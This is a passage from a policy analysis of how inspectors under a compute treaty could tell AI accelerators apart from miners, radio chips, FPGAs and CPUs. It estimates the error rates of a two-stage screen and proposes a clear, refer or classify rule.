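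That result seems harsh for a general-purpose processor with about an eighth of the H200's memory bandwidth. Drafters might try to exempt the Xeon, whose performance density is only about 2.9 even at 3.2 GHz, by adding a minimum density, but this would also exempt Nvidia's H20, which has the same density and is very good at running models.

Memory bandwidth separates the H20 from the Xeon much better, at about 4,000 GB/s against 614 GB/s. Ning and Wentzlaff found that adding architectural constraints to peak arithmetic predicted AI workload performance much better than peak arithmetic alone, with a spread of results up to 42.4 times narrower within a group of similar chips. This supports considering bandwidth, but a general exemption for chips with slow external memory would also exempt GroqChip, which doesn't need external memory. It would be safer to classify the Xeon as an accelerator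 and let the parties exempt named server processors by agreement.

### Miners and radio processors

A Bitcoin miner tries many inputs to the SHA-256 function, looking for a result below a set value. Bitmain's Antminer S19 Pro makes about 110 trillion attempts per second with 342 BM1398 chips. The machine draws about 3,250 watts, or less than 10 watts per chip, which suggests a small die. The foundry could confirm the die area, and inspectors would normally clear the chip without opening its layout.

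If they did open it, they would probably become more suspicious. A mining chip consists mostly of copies of one long circuit with an unusually high share of adders and registers. One attempt takes about 1,200 32-bit additions, so each chip performs roughly 386 trillion additions per second. The chip's TPP is zero because SHA-256 involves no multiplication, but mistakenly counting the additions as operations would give a TPP of about 12,350, not far below the H200's.

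The rough limit based on leftover adders would fail here too. At an assumed clock speed of 0.5 GHz, the chip would need about 25 million one-bit adders, enough for about 440,000 textbook bfloat16 multipliers with a TPP of around 7,000. Inspectors would have to establish what the adders do. SHA-256 is a public standard, so software could compare the unknown circuit with a reference version and check that the other copies match.

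Radio processors are different because they do multiply matrices. A mobile-phone base station uses this arithmetic to combine signals from many antennas. Inspectors could prove that its chip contains MAC units, and the verdict would then depend on how many there are. A radio chip with 20,000 16-bit units at 1 GHz has a TPP of 640, and inspectors could clear it. One with 100,000 such units at 1.5 GHz has a TPP of 4,800 and would count as an accelerator, even if the company meant it for base stations.

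### HBM without an accelerator, and an accelerator without HBM

A memory test misclassifies both the VU37P and GroqChip. The VU37P, an AMD FPGA, has HBM, but its fixed multipliers give it a TPP of only 434. Inspectors could count those multipliers in the layout, and customers need to know their width to use them, so AMD has to disclose it. Even with a cautious assumption of a 3 GHz clock, the multipliers would give a TPP of only 1,462.

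The owner could also build multipliers from the chip's 1.3 million lookup tables. If each 8-bit MAC unit used 100 tables and ran at 0.5 GHz, these units would add about 100 to the chip's TPP, and the total would still be slightly below 1,600.

GroqChip, made by the American start-up Groq, resembles a modified systolic array, according to *Tricking AI chips into Simulating the Human Brain* (2023). The design leaves much of the scheduling of operations to software. Its performance density is about 8.3, so it exceeds both upper-tier limits. Under the January 2025 US rule, a foundry or approved packaging company could still have cleared the chip by attesting that it had fewer than 30 billion transistors.

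The area formula gives an even lower count, about 21 billion, presumably because much of this die is densely packed memory. A treaty body that treated the formula as a safe upper limit would underestimate this chip's count.

*AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models* (2026) says that running a 70-billion-parameter version of Meta's Llama takes about 576 GroqChips in nine racks. Together the chips have about 132 gigabytes of memory, slightly less than one H200, but they produce about 300 tokens (words or parts of words) per second for each user, roughly ten times as many as an H100. In December 2025 Nvidia agreed to license Groq's technology, reportedly for about $20 billion.

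Those 576 chips equal about 218 H100s by TPP, far more than the 16 at which monitoring would begin under the draft by Scher and colleagues. A limit on clusters would therefore cover a typical installation, provided inspectors had classified the chip correctly.

GroqChip should be fairly easy to recognise from its layout, and much easier than a GPU. It has 409,600 8-bit units, arranged in four 320-by-320 grids beside large blocks of memory. With that many units, the chip reaches the density limit at about 0.65 GHz, and Groq runs it at 0.9 GHz.

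The quick screen misses this chip because of its old process node as well as its lack of HBM. The GC200, from the British company Graphcore, also keeps working data on the die, in 900 megabytes of memory spread over 1,472 cores. But the screen would have flagged it because it has 59.4 billion transistors and is made on a 7 nm process.

A 14 nm die with GroqChip's performance density would reach a TPP of 1,600 at about 193 square millimetres, which is 5.6 billion transistors by the area formula. Even the chip industry's proposed limit of 10 billion transistors would be too high for clearing chips at that node. A better screen would set a maximum die area for each node, based on the highest performance density achieved there.

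### Errors in a registry of 1,000 designs

Inspectors can raise a false alarm (a false positive) by classifying another kind of chip as an accelerator, or miss an accelerator (a false negative) by clearing it. Accelerators would probably be a small share of all designs, so even a fairly accurate screen would produce many more false alarms than correct alarms.

Suppose a registry receives 1,000 designs, of which 20 are accelerators, and the first screen flags 90% of the accelerators and 20% of the other 980 chips. All the rates here are illustrative, because nobody has measured real ones. The screen would flag 18 accelerators, miss two, and flag 196 other chips. Only about 8% of the flagged designs would be accelerators, so a treaty that restricted every flagged design would mostly restrict chips that aren't accelerators.

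In a second stage, inspectors read the layout and netlist of all 214 flagged designs. They recognise 95% of the accelerators among them and misclassify 2% of the others. The last column of the table shows the results for a looser first screen that flags 99% of accelerators and 40% of other chips.

| Average result | First screen only | Two stages | Two stages with a looser screen |
|---|---|---|---|
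| Designs read closely | 0 | 214 | 412 |
| Accelerators found | 18 | 17.1 | 18.8 |
| Accelerators missed | 2 | 2.9 | 1.2 |
| False alarms | 196 | 3.9 | 7.8 |

The second stage removes nearly all the false alarms, but it can't recover the two accelerators that the first screen missed, and it wrongly clears another 0.9 on average. To reduce misses, inspectors have to loosen the first screen and read more designs. If each close reading took one engineer two weeks, the readings would occupy about nine engineers for a year with the stricter screen and about 17 with the looser one. That is a small staff for an international treaty, although engineers with the right experience might be hard to hire.

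The looser screen seems worth the extra work because most false alarms cause delay and paperwork, while a foundry can make millions of chips from one missed design. IFP's *The H20 Problem* says that TSMC faced a $1 billion fine over the dies that reached Huawei.

However, the calculation is too optimistic about cheating because it gives every accelerator the same chance of detection. If five of the 20 came from a state trying to evade the treaty, and the stricter screen flagged only 20% of those, it would miss 5.5 accelerators on average instead of two. Four of those would belong to the evading state, which is the most important one to catch. The second stage might also do worse on those designs, since whoever disguised them would have expected close inspection.

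With the original rates, the stricter screen would clear about 786 designs, including two accelerators. If inspectors read 50 of the cleared designs at random, they would have only about a 12% chance of finding at least one of the two. They would do better to start with the largest dies and with designs from companies that have no obvious customers.

### Clear, refer or classify

The eight cases support a rule with three outcomes:

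- **Clear** a design if it stays below every limit under cautious assumptions about clock speed and performance density. The evidence must come from the design files or from someone other than the designer. The BM1398 passes if the foundry confirms that its die is small, and the VU37P passes once inspectors have counted its multipliers.
- **Classify** a design as an accelerator if the company declares a rate above a limit, or if inspectors find enough multipliers to exceed one at a speed the circuits can reach. The H200, RTX 5090 and GroqChip meet the first condition.
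- **Refer** every other design for closer reading, and tell the company what evidence would settle the matter. For the M1 Max and Spectrum-4 that is the netlist, while for the Xeon it is the netlist with its timing files.

Any one of HBM, a high transistor count or a regular array would be enough to refer a chip, but not to classify it. A large die with none of the three could not be cleared on that basis alone.

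Referrals would need a deadline, because a company could otherwise keep a design unclassified by answering questions slowly. A foundry takes roughly three months to make a wafer at an advanced node. Inspectors could let it start right away, provided it held the finished wafers until they reached a verdict. If the company still hadn't supplied the evidence when the wafers were finished, inspectors could count the unexplained logic as arithmetic and classify the chip on that basis.
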